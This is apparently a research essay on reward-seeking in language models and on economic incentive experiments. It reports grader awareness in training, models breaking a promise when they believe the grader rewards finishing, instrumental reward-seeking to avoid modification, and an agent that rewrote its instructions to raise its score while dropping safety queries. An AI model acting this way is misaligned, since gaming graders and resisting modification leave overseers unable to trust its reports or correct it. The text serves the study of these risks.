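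Evidence from inside newer models also shows that some represent their graders at least some of the time, although Turner argued that a model in training need not represent its reward at all. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a small share, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so some of that reward had depended on the representation. OpenAI reports that more capable models appear to be more aware of their situation, and that recognising a test has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

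### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking is a habit that training can strengthen, the choice of training tasks should affect how common it becomes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

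For example, if a model is trained for 1,000 updates on one kind of coding problem, a trick that works only on that kind can earn reward in all 1,000, and so can the general practice of working out what the grader wants. If the same updates are split equally among ten kinds of problem, the trick can earn reward in only 100, while the general practice can still earn it in all 1,000.

In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, the less likely a model is to reason about reward before training, the more varied the training has to be before such reasoning dominates. The relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so making the reasoning ten times rarer at the start multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

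But doing what the instructions ask also works across many tasks, provided that the graders reward it. Varied tasks should weaken narrow tricks, but variety alone can't determine which general strategy replaces them. That depends on how often the graders reward something other than what the instructions ask, and on which strategy the model tends towards at the start. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. The o3 study doesn't test the prediction about variety, because it compared stages of one run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks.

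### Incentives stated in a prompt

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested the simpler question of whether a model follows an incentive when a prompt spells it out. It used a game based on Holmström's theory of moral hazard in teams, which is separate from his work on career concerns. In the theory of teams, people work too little because each supplies all of his own effort but receives only part of what it produces.

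Each agent in the game has to choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying for a query and giving up an easy question of its own worth 0.35 points. In the most controlled version, the partner follows a script, so the team succeeds if the model queries and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 point in total, divided between the two agents. Querying therefore pays for the model when

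its share of the point > 0.35 + query cost.

At a query cost of 0.10, the model loses 0.45 points by helping, so it should help if its share is above 45 percent. With a share of 40 percent, it should refuse, even though helping would gain the team 0.55 points overall.

Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models, at nine different query costs. For three of them, the share at which they began to query more than half the time was close to the predicted one:

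| Model | Average error in the threshold | Queries when it would lose 0.05 | Queries when it would break even | Queries when it would gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

The error makes Opus look more self-interested than it was. Across all decisions where querying would have lost it points, Opus queried 46 percent of the time. It must therefore have queried more often when its share was well below the threshold than when it was just below, which no model of a self-interested agent would predict.

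The other two models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every share tested, so they had no threshold to measure. Muse responded to its share, querying 23 percentage points more often when the share was high than when it was low. Fable barely responded, and queried in 98 percent of the decisions where querying would lose it points. When asked, it always correctly identified the option that would earn it more points, so misunderstanding doesn't explain its choices. In their written reasoning, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Training may have given them this priority, but the experiment can't establish where it came from.

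Fable also didn't always put others first. When its partner wasn't scripted, so that a query no longer guaranteed success, Fable queried 56 percent of the time if queries were free and 6 percent of the time if they cost 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol queried 99 percent of the time at that same cost. Its rate fell to 70 percent at a cost of 0.30, where the two agents would do equally well if both queried or both kept their own points, and to 4 percent at 0.40. A model's response to a stated incentive in one game may therefore be a poor guide to its response in another.

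Malenfant also found that optimising for results could remove the effort that the game was meant to reward. In the standard game, the most appealing option was always the unsafe one, though the instructions didn't say so. Malenfant had Muse repeatedly review its own attempts and rewrite its instructions to raise the score. Its team success rose from 22 to 100 percent, while its query rate fell from 51 to 0.3 percent, because the new instructions included this pattern and the agents no longer needed to ask. When Malenfant made appeal unrelated to safety, success fell to 12.5 percent, and when the least appealing option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. Muse kept following the rule that had earned points earlier, although querying would still have revealed the right answer.

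### Paying for a better model

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that uses language models to do a client's work. The client sees the quality of the result and pays the agent a share of its value. The agent secretly chooses between a cheap model and a more capable one, and decides how many tokens, or pieces of text, to pay for. More tokens improve the answer, but by less and less. If the agent chooses the number that suits it best,

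quality = model's best possible quality × (1 − minimum share / agent's share).

The minimum share is the lowest one at which the agent would pay for any tokens from that model.

Suppose the cheap model can reach 60 percent accuracy and has a minimum share of 5 percent, while the capable one can reach 90 percent and has a minimum of 10 percent. The agent uses the cheap model until the agent's share reaches about 42 percent, then switches to the capable one, and accuracy jumps from 53 to 68 percent. If the agent had only the capable model, the client would do best to pay 32 percent. With both available, the client does best to pay 42 percent, because the agent would use the cheap model for a smaller share.

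Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to six pairs of open models, using mathematics problems and questions from many academic subjects. When client and agent then learned by trial and error, both settled close to the predicted strategies. But the agent was a simple learning algorithm that never read a contract; it tried different models and token budgets and came to favour those that earned it the most. The result supports the theory as a description of a program that uses language models to maximise its payoff, but does not show how a language model would respond to the same offer.

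### Would a model work for its reputation?

The studies by Malenfant and by Sreenivas and Larson do not test career concerns, because the agents' payoffs in both depend on results and costs, not on what anyone concludes about their ability. In Malenfant's main experiments, even the warnings that agents posted for each other were anonymous.

Højmark and colleagues describe the closest parallel to a career concern in the o3 study, which they call instrumental reward-seeking. A model that does this seeks the grader's approval in order to get something later, such as influence or protection from modification. A model could also want approval for its own sake. Their method doesn't distinguish the two, since both kinds of model would break the promise if they believed that the grader rewarded finishing. A model that wanted to avoid modification would match Holmström's manager only if whether it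 was modified depended on what the evaluator concluded about its ability.

Holmström's theory suggests a more direct test. A model could do a job for a fixed payment, for a client who will choose contractors for later jobs by their estimated ability. Each result affects that estimate less as the record grows, so a model with career concerns should check its work more carefully for a new client than for one who has seen many of its results. It should make no special effort if there are no later jobs. A model that checks its work from habit should be equally careful in every case.

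If the prompt assigned points to the later jobs, however, they would be another stated payoff, and GPT-5.6 Sol might well calculate the right amount of effort without caring about its reputation in ordinary use. A stronger test would leave out the points and change what the model believes about its own future, perhaps with invented documents like those in the o3 study. One copy could learn that its developers use early results to decide which models to keep, and another that they have already decided. If the first copy worked harder on the same task with the same grader, that would be evidence of a career concern.
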